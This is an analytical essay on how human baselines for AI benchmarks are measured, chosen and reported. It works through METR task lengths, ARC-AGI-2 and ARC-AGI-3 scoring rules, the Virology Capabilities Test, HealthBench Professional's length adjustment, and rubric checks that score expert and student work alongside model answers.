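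There are fairly convincing reasons to leave out failures when setting the length of a task. A person who gave up after 20 minutes hasn't shown that the task takes 20 minutes. METR has also argued that its participants had too little incentive to persist, so their failure rate is a poor guide to what people can do. But leaving out failures also leaves out slow people who ran out of time. If two of the six who failed would have finished in 16 hours, including them would raise the geometric mean from 4 hours to 6.3.

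The larger problem is that people can misread the result. In this example, most of those who tried the "four-hour task" failed, but the label suggests that a competent engineer would finish it in four hours. Critics have calculated that if failures counted for people as they do for models in METR's method, people would have a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours. On METR's original task collection, which the critics used, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes, about one and a half times the human figure.

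Participants may have given up when persisting wasn't worth the money. If so, their 1.5 hours reflects their pay as well as their skill, and the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5 is the better engineer. Such comparisons are very sensitive to this effect. On the success rates METR recorded, the fitted curves put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of people at practically every task length. If well-motivated people would succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks, the model would fall behind on anything longer than about 36 minutes. A time horizon is best understood as a measure of task difficulty, based on how long people take when they succeed. Comparing a model with people also requires knowing how often people with a good reason to finish succeed at each task length.

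The long end of the scale is also weak because most of its task lengths are estimates. After METR enlarged its task collection, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but measured human times for only 5 of them. The interval for Opus 4.5 already extends past twelve hours, so horizons for stronger models depend heavily on those estimates.

### What developers report about their baselines

Readers can check for these problems only if the evaluator describes the human study. Under the STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer that uses a human baseline in a chemical or biological test should report who the participants were, how it recruited them and elicited their performance, what they scored, and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or infeasible and offer another point of comparison.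 STREAM grades the reporting rather than the study, so a developer can still score well by clearly describing a poor baseline.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed of their time. Together they at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but no single test was covered as fully. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

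The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison with experts is far more informative for judging the risk than a comparison with the previous model.

One of the added human scores shows why STREAM asks about differences between the two tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, the experts had to pick out every correct statement, while Gemini only had to choose a single correct answer, which is much easier. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier format and 44% on the harder one, and the older o1 scored 59% and 35%, although the two versions also had slightly different questions. So a model could lead the experts by 15 points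 or more just because it had the easier format. To compare Gemini with the experts fairly, somebody would have to give both the same version.

### Separating hard questions from unanswerable ones

Evaluators can separate human failures from questions with no good answer by asking each participant to answer the question and to judge whether it is answerable. The three raters in *EgoIntent* did both for 320 short first-person videos, each cut off just before the outcome of an action.

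| Question | Human score | Share answerable | Human score divided by share | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the person trying to do? | 78.3 | 91.6% | 85 | 59.7 |
| Why? | 73.1 | 84.9% | 86 | 56.2 |
| What comes next? | 60.8 | 70.8% | 86 | 45.5 |

Human raters scored much lower on predicting the next action than on recognising the current goal, but nearly all of the drop comes from questions that they thought had no good answer. Raters got zero whenever they called a question unanswerable, so dividing their score by the share of questions they called answerable gives a rough estimate of how they did on the rest. That estimate is about the same for all three kinds of question.

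A rater can call a question unanswerable after missing a clue, so one rater isn't enough. If two people answer well and a third says it can't be done, the third has probably missed something, but if all three say so, the fault is more likely to be in the question. The raters agreed less about next actions (0.44) than about current goals (0.68), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so individual verdicts on next actions deserve less trust.

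For next actions, the raters also saw several reasonable answers in 32.8% of the samples, and in another 29.1% they thought nobody could reliably predict what would happen. The scoring compares each answer with what the person in the video actually did, so in the first group a sensible alternative can lose marks. The evaluator could fix those questions by accepting the alternatives, but could only remove the unpredictable ones or give credit for saying that the video doesn't show enough.

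The zeros also make the comparison with models unfair to people. A model that always answers can earn marks on questions that a rater declined, so the 15-point human lead on next actions is probably an underestimate.

### Are the questions in Humanity's First Exam easy for people?

Some benchmarks depend on the claim that people find them easy. Google's Humanity's First Exam has 544 elementary questions, in 136 families of one original question and three variants. According to *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), reviewers had to mark each original question as easily solvable without special knowledge. That mark is a reviewer's judgment about people, made without measuring their performance.

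*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers also tested people. Four raters each tried the original questions once and averaged 90.8%, and every question in the final set had correct answers from at least three of them. If the average covers the final set, about 37% of its questions had one wrong answer out of four. If the researchers kept only questions that at least three raters had answered correctly, that selection raised the human average.

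There is good evidence that most people can answer the original questions, but not that they do so without mistakes. The five best models got 96% to 98% of all 544 questions right on a single try, which is above the raters' average on the originals.

The benchmark's main measure is stricter. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, and the five best models averaged 85.8% on it. The raters made only single attempts, so their results can't provide a human score on this measure. If every answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do much better, because someone who understands a question once will usually understand it again. To learn whether 85.8% is below human reliability, the researchers would need people to answer all four questions in a family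 four times each too.

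## Choosing which human result to compare with

A human study produces many results, and test-makers usually publish one of them as "human performance". Suppose five working chemists answer the same ten questions and get 7, 6, 5, 5 and 4 right. The number of chemists who answer each question correctly, from the easiest to the hardest, is 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0. Test-makers could report at least six different human scores from these fifty answers.

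| Human result | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 54% | How well does a typical chemist do? |
| Median score | 50% | What does the middle chemist score? |
| Majority vote | 60% | How well do the five do if they vote on each answer? |
| Best individual | 70% | Can any one of these chemists match the model? |
| At least two solved it | 80% | How much of the test have people shown to be solvable? |
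| At least one solved it | 90% | How well could the group do if it always knew whose answer to trust? |

A model that answers seven questions correctly is well ahead of the typical chemist, level with the best one, and behind the 80% of questions that at least two chemists solved. The right comparison depends on the claim. A company that wants to give a chemist's work to the model needs to compare it with the average chemist, since that is roughly whom it would otherwise employ. Anyone who calls the model superhuman needs to compare it with the best individuals, or with a team of them who have time to confer.

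The 80% figure helps check that the questions have findable answers, but it is a poor target for a model because neither the vote nor any individual chemist reached it.

If the five had been adults picked at random, the same 54% would be an estimate of the average adult's score, and it would be weak evidence of how well experts do.

Tests that count time or actions often use the *median success*, the middle result among people who finished. It shows how quickly someone who can do a task usually does it, but not how many people can't do it. METR's task lengths, which leave out failed runs, have the same limitation.

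Some of these figures also rise with the number of people tested. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two people will solve it 26% of the time in a group of five, 62% of the time in a group of ten, and almost always in a group of fifty. The best individual score rises too, partly through luck, so an evaluator who wants to know how good the best person is should retest that person on new questions. Testing more people makes the average more precise but doesn't tend to raise it.

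### ARC-AGI-2 and the human score of 100%

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid.

The foundation's leaderboard lists people at 100% because each puzzle was solved by at least two participants within two attempts. The figure isn't any one person's score, since each participant attempted only about 33 of the more than 1,800 test grids.

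A critic estimates from the technical report that the human average is about 53% or lower. AI models get their official scores on 120 "semi-private" puzzles, which the foundation does not publish. A chart in the report shows that about 4.8 participants solved each of these puzzles on average, and nine or ten people usually attempted a puzzle. That is a success rate of 53% if nine people tried it and 48% if ten did.

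This estimate is rough because the critic had to read the 4.8 off a chart, and because the nine or ten attempts are an average for the whole pool, so the semi-private puzzles may have had more or fewer. The foundation has also published higher averages of 60% and 75%. The 75% covers all the final puzzles, and the easier public training puzzles seem to dominate it. It is unclear which puzzles the 60% covers.

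Two features of the study probably make 53% too high. First, about a third of the puzzles have more than one test grid, and the foundation kept a puzzle if at least two people each solved one or more of its grids. If the chart uses the same rule, it counts some people as solvers who solved only part of a puzzle. Second, the foundation used the same results to choose the puzzles, so new participants would probably do a little worse. If only 10% of people can solve a puzzle, a group of ten will still include at least two solvers about 26% of the time, and the puzzle's recorded success rate will then be at least 20%, double the true rate.

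The pay scheme, by contrast, may have lowered the human result. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each solved puzzle, on top of a fee of $115 to $150, so they could earn more by skipping hard puzzles. If many did, 53% understates what they could do with a reason to persist.

Ambiguous puzzles would lower human scores too. The designers allowed two attempts partly because some puzzles have more than one reasonable answer. If two answers are equally good, a faultless solver can try both, but with three, the solver fails one time in three. Ambiguity is probably not the main reason for the low human average, because it should hold models back as well, and models now score far higher. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the foundation's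 2026 competition scored 91.25% on a private set.

Difficulty and limited persistence therefore probably explain more of people's errors than ambiguity does. The main reason to doubt this is that models may have learned the designers' habits from published puzzles, which would help them pick the intended answer among several reasonable ones. The foundation suspects something similar. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical report on its next benchmark, describes Gemini 3 using ARC's own colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither.

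Claude Opus 5 scores more than 35 points above the average human participant. A reader who takes 100% as the human score will instead conclude that it is about ten points behind people.

### Who finished the games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games called environments. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Each environment has several levels that build on one another.

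ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the general public at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for every environment the participant completed. Participants saw each environment once, had a single attempt at it, and received the same prompt and list of available actions as the models. The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives a slightly higher count of 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. An environment could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had completed all its levels.

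ARC Prize summarises the result as 100% solvable by humans, which is correct as a statement about the environments. It has also published every play of the 25 public environments, which lets readers calculate other summaries:

- At least two people completed each of the 25 environments (100%).
- More than half of the players completed the environment in 6 of the 25 (24%).
- Players completed the environment in 145 of 342 plays (42%).

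One environment, lp85, accounts for 54 of the plays but only 15 of the completions. The completion rate is 45% without it, and also 45% when every environment is given equal weight. Rates for individual environments range from 2 out of 14 to 10 out of 10.

These figures don't support Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people "reliably score >90%" on the benchmark. Anyone who saw only the 100% figure could easily make the same mistake.

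Pay may have lowered the completion rate here too. Participants earned $5 for each completed environment and had a fixed amount of time, which gave them a reason to skip hard environments. According to the technical report, a few rushed through, abandoning hard environments to try more of the easy ones. The researchers excluded those sessions and attributed the behaviour to a misunderstanding of the incentives. It seems more likely that these participants understood the incentives correctly, and others may have skipped hard environments less obviously.

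### How ARC-AGI-3 compares actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes, compared with a human baseline for each level. The current rule, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, is

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Squaring the ratio makes blind trial and error expensive. A model that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level. (The formula printed in the technical report applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the report's own text and the scoring documentation both give 115%.)

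Each level is weighted by its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. In an environment with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so a model that completes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it plays. No environment score can exceed 100%, and the total score is the average of the environment scores.

Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 14, 20, 28 and 40 actions, and a model finishes it in 40. The model's score depends on which person the evaluator uses as the baseline.

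| Baseline | Actions | Model's score on the level |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest finisher | 10 | 6% |
| Second-fastest finisher (original rule) | 14 | 12% |
| Upper median of finishers (current rule) | 20 | 25% |
| Average of finishers | 22.4 | 31% |
| Slowest finisher | 40 | 100% |

The *upper median* is the middle finisher, or the slower of the middle two when the number of finishers is even. With either four or five finishers, it is the one in third place.

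This median includes only people who finished the level. If ten people had tried the level and only five had finished, the baseline would still be 20 actions and the model would still score 25%. Yet the model would have done at least as well as the slowest finisher and the five people who failed, or six of the ten. A model that scores 25% on a level can therefore be better than the typical participant.

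ARC Prize's table partly shows what people score under this rule, because it lists how many levels each person completed in the five public environments that exactly ten people played. Players finished these environments 56% of the time. With credit for partly completed environments, their average score could be at most 67%, before any deduction for extra actions. The average for all 25 public environments is probably lower, since the other 20 have a lower completion rate.

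### Why ARC Prize changed the baseline

Under the original rule, models had to meet a much higher standard than the one behind the human figure of 100%. The human figure required two participants to finish each environment, while a perfect model score required matching the second-best of ten people on every level, who could be a different person each time. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at the launch that the benchmark did not measure people and machines on the same scale.

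The scale also counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason between moves for as long as it likes without penalty. People had about 20 minutes per environment, with a hard limit of 30, and their bonus didn't depend on using few actions. For them, trying a move is often quicker than thinking it through. Part of a model's advantage in action count may therefore come from reasoning that the scale doesn't count, rather than from learning faster.

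After receiving nearly a million results from the public environments, ARC Prize moved the baseline from the second-best player to the median and raised the limit per level from 100% to 115%. It gave two reasons. First, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible, however well the player did afterwards, so one person's lucky run could set a baseline that lowered every later player's score. Second, under the old limit, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level except one still ended up below 100%, because the good levels could not make up for the bad one.

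Both changes are reasonable, and the median better describes ordinary competent play. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about 0.5 percentage points, which is surprisingly little given that the model's score in the example above rose from 12% to 25%.

One reason is that the two baselines often come from the same person. If two or three people finish a level, the upper median is the second-fastest result, which was already the baseline. In 5 of the 25 public environments, only two or three people finished the last and most heavily weighted level, so its baseline didn't change. Another likely reason is that models at the time completed very few levels, so changing the baseline could not raise their scores much. The 0.5-point figure should not be applied to later models that finish most levels.

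Even a small change can reorder models when scores are very low. At launch, The Decoder listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 third with 0.25%. The April version of the *ARC-AGI-3* report, which uses the new rule, lists Opus first with 0.50% and Gemini second with 0.40%. The new rule can't fully explain the reordering, because it can only raise scores, and GPT 5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%.

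The higher limit also means that a model can now score 100% without matching the median baseline on every level, although ARC Prize says that a model with 100% matched or beat it on all of them. For example, in an environment with five levels, a model could score 115% on level 5, 100% on levels 2 to 4, and 25% on level 1, where it took twice as many actions as the baseline. The surplus on level 5 is 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, which exactly offsets the shortfall on level 1, so the model scores 100% for the environment.

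### Where models stand against the ARC-AGI-3 players

Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning between requests. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. That median leaves out everyone who failed the level, so the comparison understates Astra's lead over the typical participant.

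By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal, covering the results ARC Prize released on 4 December, reports that the model kept its reasoning between moves to get that score, and that it scored 70.3% with the standard harness, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% when it kept its reasoning and 49.8% with the standard harness.

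The gap between the two harnesses had already caused a dispute in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. At the time, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's official score was 7.8% and that OpenAI measured 38.3% with its own settings. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that general settings available to every customer were acceptable if testers reported them along with the cost, although differences between companies could make their models harder to compare. He still ruled out software built for the benchmark.

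*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) draws the opposite lesson from the September results. A common harness is sensible for comparing models with each other, but the version that keeps the model's reasoning is fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human participants could remember their thoughts between moves. If the added software contains no knowledge of the games, the model still has to work out their rules.

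GPT-6.2 Astra probably did better than the average participant even with the standard harness, although its score of 70.3% appears to put it 30 points below people. The average participant could have scored at most 67% on the five public environments with complete records, and the official scores come from a private set that the foundation describes as significantly harder. Without human results on the private games, it is unclear whether Gemini, which scored 49.8%, also did better than the average participant.

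The human results come from people who had never seen anything like these games, but the models' scores may not reflect a first encounter, because developers of recent models have known the format since March and could have trained on similar games. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less on a private collection of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, which is consistent with such training but doesn't prove it.

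### A test on which experts score low

ARC-AGI-3's human figure of 100% overstates how well most people perform. On the Virology Capabilities Test, readers may underrate a model if they compare its score with 100%. Virologists reportedly averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, in a strict format that gives credit only for identifying every correct statement. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% in the same format, about twice the expert average.

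Competent people can score this low because they get credit for a question only if they judge every statement in it correctly. Suppose a question has five statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the judgments are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or 22%. By the same arithmetic, a model that judges about 85% of statements correctly would score 44%, twice the virologist's score, though that does not mean it knows twice as much.

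A low average also doesn't show how good the best experts are. If different virologists answer different questions correctly, a group of them could do far better than 22%, as the chemists did. If almost nobody gets a question right, it may be extremely hard or its answer key may be wrong, and finding out which would require an item audit.

The choice of human result matters for safety decisions because a model could be well ahead of one result and behind another. If the worry is that a model could give a novice the help that an experienced virologist would give, the natural reference is the average virologist's score, which o3 had already exceeded on this test. If the question is whether a model would add anything to a skilled team, the evaluator needs the score of such a team, with time to discuss the answers.

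These scores date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since o3, so the lead over the average virologist has probably grown. To measure that lead, an evaluator would have to give newer models the same questions in the same strict format.

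## Scoring human work with the same rubric and judge

An essay or a consultation note has no answer key, so evaluators can't estimate the highest attainable score by counting errors in the key. Instead, they can score good human work with the same rubric and judge they use for the model, without labelling the work as human, as in the candour example. The check has five steps.

1. Collect work at three or more quality levels. The evidence for the levels has to come from outside the rubric, or the check is circular. For the candour test, the evaluator could use answers that careful professionals wrote in an hour, answers they wrote in three minutes, and good answers from which somebody has deleted the one admission that mattered.
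2. Hide the origin. Remove names, give everything the same layout, and mix human and model answers in random order. Anyone who is asked to guess which answers are human should do so after the scoring.
3. Match length and format by setting people and models the same limits, or else record both. Trimming or padding human work afterwards can change its quality.
4. Score everything in one batch, with the judge, instructions and settings that the model's answers get. If the judge sees expert reference answers, remove any answer from the references before scoring it.
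5. Check whether the levels come out in the right order and how much of the scale separates them.

Suppose three rushed answers score 2, 3 and 4, and three careful ones score 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. The careful answer scores higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, or 89%, compared with 50% by chance, so the order is mostly right. But the averages are 3 and 4.5, so a large difference in care raises the average by only 1.5 points on a 10-point scale, and a half-point difference between two models may matter more than it appears to.

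### Reading the result

If expert work scores near the top and weaker work scores lower in order of quality, readers can take the scores roughly at face value, and a model at 40% has a lot of room to improve. However, a ceiling effect may hide a model's lead over the experts.

If experts score in the middle of the scale, we don't know whether anyone can reach the upper half. Several experts could test this by working together on the best answers they can write, with the rubric in front of them. If their answers score 9 for candour, the range above 4.5 is usable, but if they score 5, most of that range probably isn't.

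When experts score below models, the models may be better at the task, or the instrument may be measuring something besides quality. An evaluator cannot tell which from the scores alone.

The worst result is that rushed, careful and damaged answers all get about the same score, say 4. The instrument then doesn't measure what separates them, and a model's 4 means very little. Models of different strengths can provide a rougher version of this check. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) ran eight models, from flagships to lightweight ones, on eight medical benchmarks and dropped any benchmark on which the standard deviation of their scores was 4 points or less, including the original HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations. Human work is better evidence, because eight models might really be about equally good at something, whereas an answer with its key admission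 deleted is certainly worse than the original.

### Why good human work can score low

Experts may score low because the task is hard, because the rubric rewards length or coverage, or because the judge gives higher scores to writing that sounds like a model's. (A judge that is harsh on everyone lowers the models' scores too, so harshness doesn't explain why experts score lower than models.) Four tests on the same expert answers help to separate these explanations.

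| Test | If the task is demanding | If the rubric rewards coverage | If the judge prefers model prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add correct but unnecessary material | Little change | Scores rise | Little change |
| Have a model reword the answers without changing their content | Little change | Little change | Scores rise |
| Have people mark all the answers blind with the same rubric | Experts stay low | Experts stay low | Experts gain on the models |
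| Give the experts more time or let them work together, at the same length | Scores rise | Little change | Little change |

More than one explanation can be true. If the expert answers average 44 as written, 47 after rewording and 56 after padding, the judge somewhat prefers model prose, but coverage affects the scores much more.

*WHBench*, a benchmark of 47 questions on women's health, shows how easily a rubric could penalise a concise expert. Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) collected answers to each question from four to six clinicians. These answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. The rubric has 23 criteria, so a 94-word answer has about four words per criterion, and the judge fails every criterion that an answer does not clearly and explicitly meet.

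An accurate and safe answer would score 75% under the rubric if it failed the four completeness criteria (which include alternative diagnoses and follow-up) and left out social circumstances, a statement of uncertainty and a guideline citation. That is below the 80% that counts as correct. Some of those omissions could matter to a patient, but others are normal in a short answer.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 72.1%, which Maurya and colleagues interpret as leaving substantial room for improvement. They gave the judge the clinicians' answers as references but reported no rubric score for them. Scoring those answers, about 210 in all, would have taken little work and shown whether 72.1% is low.

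### Physicians on HealthBench Professional

OpenAI published a score for human experts on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks it released in April 2026. In each task, a clinician asks a chatbot for help with a consultation, a document or medical research. Physicians wrote a rubric for each task, and GPT-5.4 judges the answers. OpenAI also had physicians write their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the physicians' answers scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical professionals.

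The physicians' score appears to be adjusted for answer length, since the scores published beside it for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match the length-adjusted scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). On that basis, the results compare as follows.

| Answers from | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
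| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.6 |

GPT-5.5 scored eight points more than the physicians. The table also shows that the clinicians' workspace accounts for about 11 points of ChatGPT for Clinicians' 15-point lead, since GPT-5.4 scores 48.1 without it.

All these scores come from tasks that OpenAI chose to be hard for its models. In about a third of them, doctors deliberately looked for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. Suppose hard conversations make up 20% of an original pool and 70% of the test. A model that scores 40 on them and 80 on the rest would average 72 on the pool but 52 on the test. For the same reason, the physicians' 43.7 doesn't estimate how well they handle ordinary requests.

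The task selection probably puts the models at a disadvantage compared with physicians. Tasks that exposed a model's weaknesses tend to lower the scores of similar models, while physicians' weaknesses presumably played no part in the selection. The models' lead might well be larger on ordinary tasks.

### Adjusting scores for length

Completeness is one of the qualities that the physicians' rubrics assess, as OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* explains, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. To estimate the effect, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how their scores changed with length. It then corrected for a straight-line relationship. For HealthBench Professional, with scores from 0 to 1, the formula is

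adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000)

A 4,400-character answer is 2,400 characters over the reference length, so it loses 2,400 × 0.0000294 = 0.071, or about 7 points out of 100. A 2,000-character answer keeps its score, and a shorter one gains points.

Adjusting for length can change how models rank. On the original HealthBench, where the penalty is about twice as steep, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score of five OpenAI models (64.2) but the lowest adjusted score (50.9), because its answers averaged over 4,200 characters. On the version of HealthBench that uses only the most thoroughly validated criteria, the penalty is 0.2 points per 500 characters, compared with 3 points for the full set. Models already score about 95 on the validated criteria, which leaves little room for longer answers to score higher. Length may also help mainly with criteria that physicians agree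 on less.

The physicians' lead over GPT-5.1 on HealthBench Professional also depends on the adjustment. GPT-5.1 had a raw score of 48.0, and its answers averaged 4,863 characters. If the physicians' 43.7 is an adjusted score, their raw score was higher than 48.0 only if their answers averaged more than about 3,460 characters. If their answers averaged roughly 600 characters, like those of the clinicians in *WHBench*, their raw score was about 40 and the adjustment added 4 points.

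The correction is sensible but approximate. It comes from models that OpenAI set to write longer or shorter answers, and an extra paragraph from a doctor may add more or less value than one from a model. The correction also raises the bottom of the scale, since a blank answer with a raw score of zero would receive 5.9 points for brevity.

### Are the models' answers better than the physicians'?

Most of the models stay ahead of the physicians after the adjustment for length, so length does not fully explain their lead. Bias in the judge is a more serious concern, because GPT-5.4 marked its own answers and a model judge may give higher scores to prose like its own.

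*InclusionMed* tested 22 models on HealthBench Professional, again with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and grouped the tasks into five kinds of work, including diagnosis, treatment planning and follow-up. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored at least 58.4 on every kind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 61.4, and reached 91.2 on healthcare services and management. A preference for GPT-5.4's own wording doesn't explain Claude's scores, although a preference for model prose in general might. The results also suggest that the physicians' 43.7 is well below the highest attainable score.

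OpenAI has also run a comparison with human judges. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that physicians, again with unlimited time and internet access, wrote answers to representative health conversations, and a second group of physicians compared these with models' answers in 3,500 reviews. The reviewers rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher for accuracy, completeness and communication, among other qualities. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* adds that the model less often missed a warning sign or failed to ask for context it needed.

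This is fairly strong evidence that the models' lead isn't just an effect of using a model as the judge. Length or a familiar chatbot style might still have influenced the reviewers, which the padding and rewording tests could reveal. The format may also handicap doctors. In the original HealthBench, physicians working without AI scored lowest, and The Decoder pointed out that doctors do not normally write chat-style answers. Letting doctors write practice answers and get feedback would reduce this handicap. Leading models probably now write better answers to such questions than physicians do, but the size of their lead is uncertain, and it is little evidence of how well they would examine a patient.

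A single average for physicians is also of limited use for judging scores within a specialty. Among the ten leading models on *InclusionMed*, psychiatry scores ranged from 23.0 for Qwen3.8 Max to 70.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Without psychiatrists' scores on the same tasks, we can't tell how poor 23.0 is. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) recommends reporting results by domain and calibrating them against human experts, among other reference points. It identified 332 mental health conversations in the original HealthBench, only about three of which (0.9%) concerned psychosis. Even with answers from the best psychiatrists, three conversations would provide a very weak reference point.

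### Student and model essays in Korean

The rubric needs examining even when the judges are human. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the marks for 30 Korean argumentative essays. Students wrote six, two each from elementary, middle and high school. GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 wrote six each, prompted to write at the same three school levels. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature marked every essay on a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria.

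The study only partly hid the essays' sources. The three readers had previously guessed the sources of other essays, learned the answers, and helped build the rubric from the features they had noticed. They marked the 30 essays without source labels but recorded a guess at each one's source. Their marks may therefore reflect their guesses as well as the writing.

The models' essays averaged 71.8 and the students' 53.4, a gap of 18.35 points. When the analysis compared essays at the same school level, the model's essay scored higher in 47 of 48 pairs. Two formal criteria produced 44.7% of the gap:

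- Spelling and related writing conventions contributed 4.72 points. The models' essays got full marks in all 72 ratings.
- A register suited to the genre contributed 3.47 points. The models' essays got full marks in 70 of 72 ratings.

Without these two criteria, the students would still be about 10 points behind. Most of that gap comes from criteria such as complete paragraphs, sentence construction and sufficient evidence.

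The students beat the models' average by 3.06 points on creative content, 1.18 on natural Korean phrasing and 0.75 on creative expression. The three readers agreed poorly on these criteria. The reliability of their average score was between 0.23 and 0.41, where 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.82 for the total score. The students' advantage in creativity is therefore much less certain than the models' advantage in spelling.

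The rubric's weights have little effect on the gap. The rubric gives half its points to expression, while an official framework from the National Institute of Korean Language gives expression only 10 points out of 45. If expression had the official share, and content and organisation split the remaining points in their current proportion, the gap would be about 19 points.

The students' scores rose by 21.5 points from elementary to high school, as they should under a sound rubric, although two essays per level are weak evidence. The models' lead over the students shrank from 24.75 points at elementary level to 8.63 at high school. Part of the lead at elementary level may be an artefact of the task, because the models were prompted to write like young pupils. Flawless spelling arguably fails to do that, but it earns full marks under the rubric.

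These models outscored schoolchildren on this rubric, mainly by writing correct and well-organised prose. Park and Han do not treat the higher total as evidence of better writing in every respect. The comparison also did not measure how much of the scale a skilled adult writer would use.

### Professional writers as the reference

Professional work would anchor the top of a writing scale much better, but disagreement among readers becomes a central problem when the work is creative. Park and Han cite research by Marco and colleagues (2025) in which evaluations of AI creative writing varied with readers' priorities. Suppose one reader values originality and gives a novelist's story 9 and a model's story 5, while another values a tidy plot and gives the novelist 5 and the model 9. Both stories average 7, so the scale appears unable to distinguish them even though each reader sees a large difference.

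An evaluator who scores professional stories with a rubric needs several readers per story and should report each reader's scores by criterion. Unpublished stories are safest, because a reader who recognises a published story knows that a person wrote it, and a model judge may have seen the story and its reviews in training.

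## Judging models when there is no human baseline

Evaluators lack a human score for comparison for three main reasons. Sometimes people could do the task, but testing them would be too expensive or, as with testing whether a novice could make a nerve agent, dangerous. Other tasks, such as the hardest problems in FrontierMath, are too hard for nearly everyone. Finally, researchers often score models for traits such as consistency, candour about their own reasoning and *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering users too readily), but they seldom score people for these traits, although doing so would usually be cheap and safe.

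### Estimates and earlier models

When testing people is impractical, evaluators can ask experts how people would do, as METR did for most of its longest tasks. Experts who already know the solution may underestimate how long others need to find it. Evaluators can partly check for this by having the experts also estimate times for tasks that people have completed. If the experts guess four hours for tasks that took six, evaluators can raise their other estimates by half, although the error may be larger for tasks that take days.

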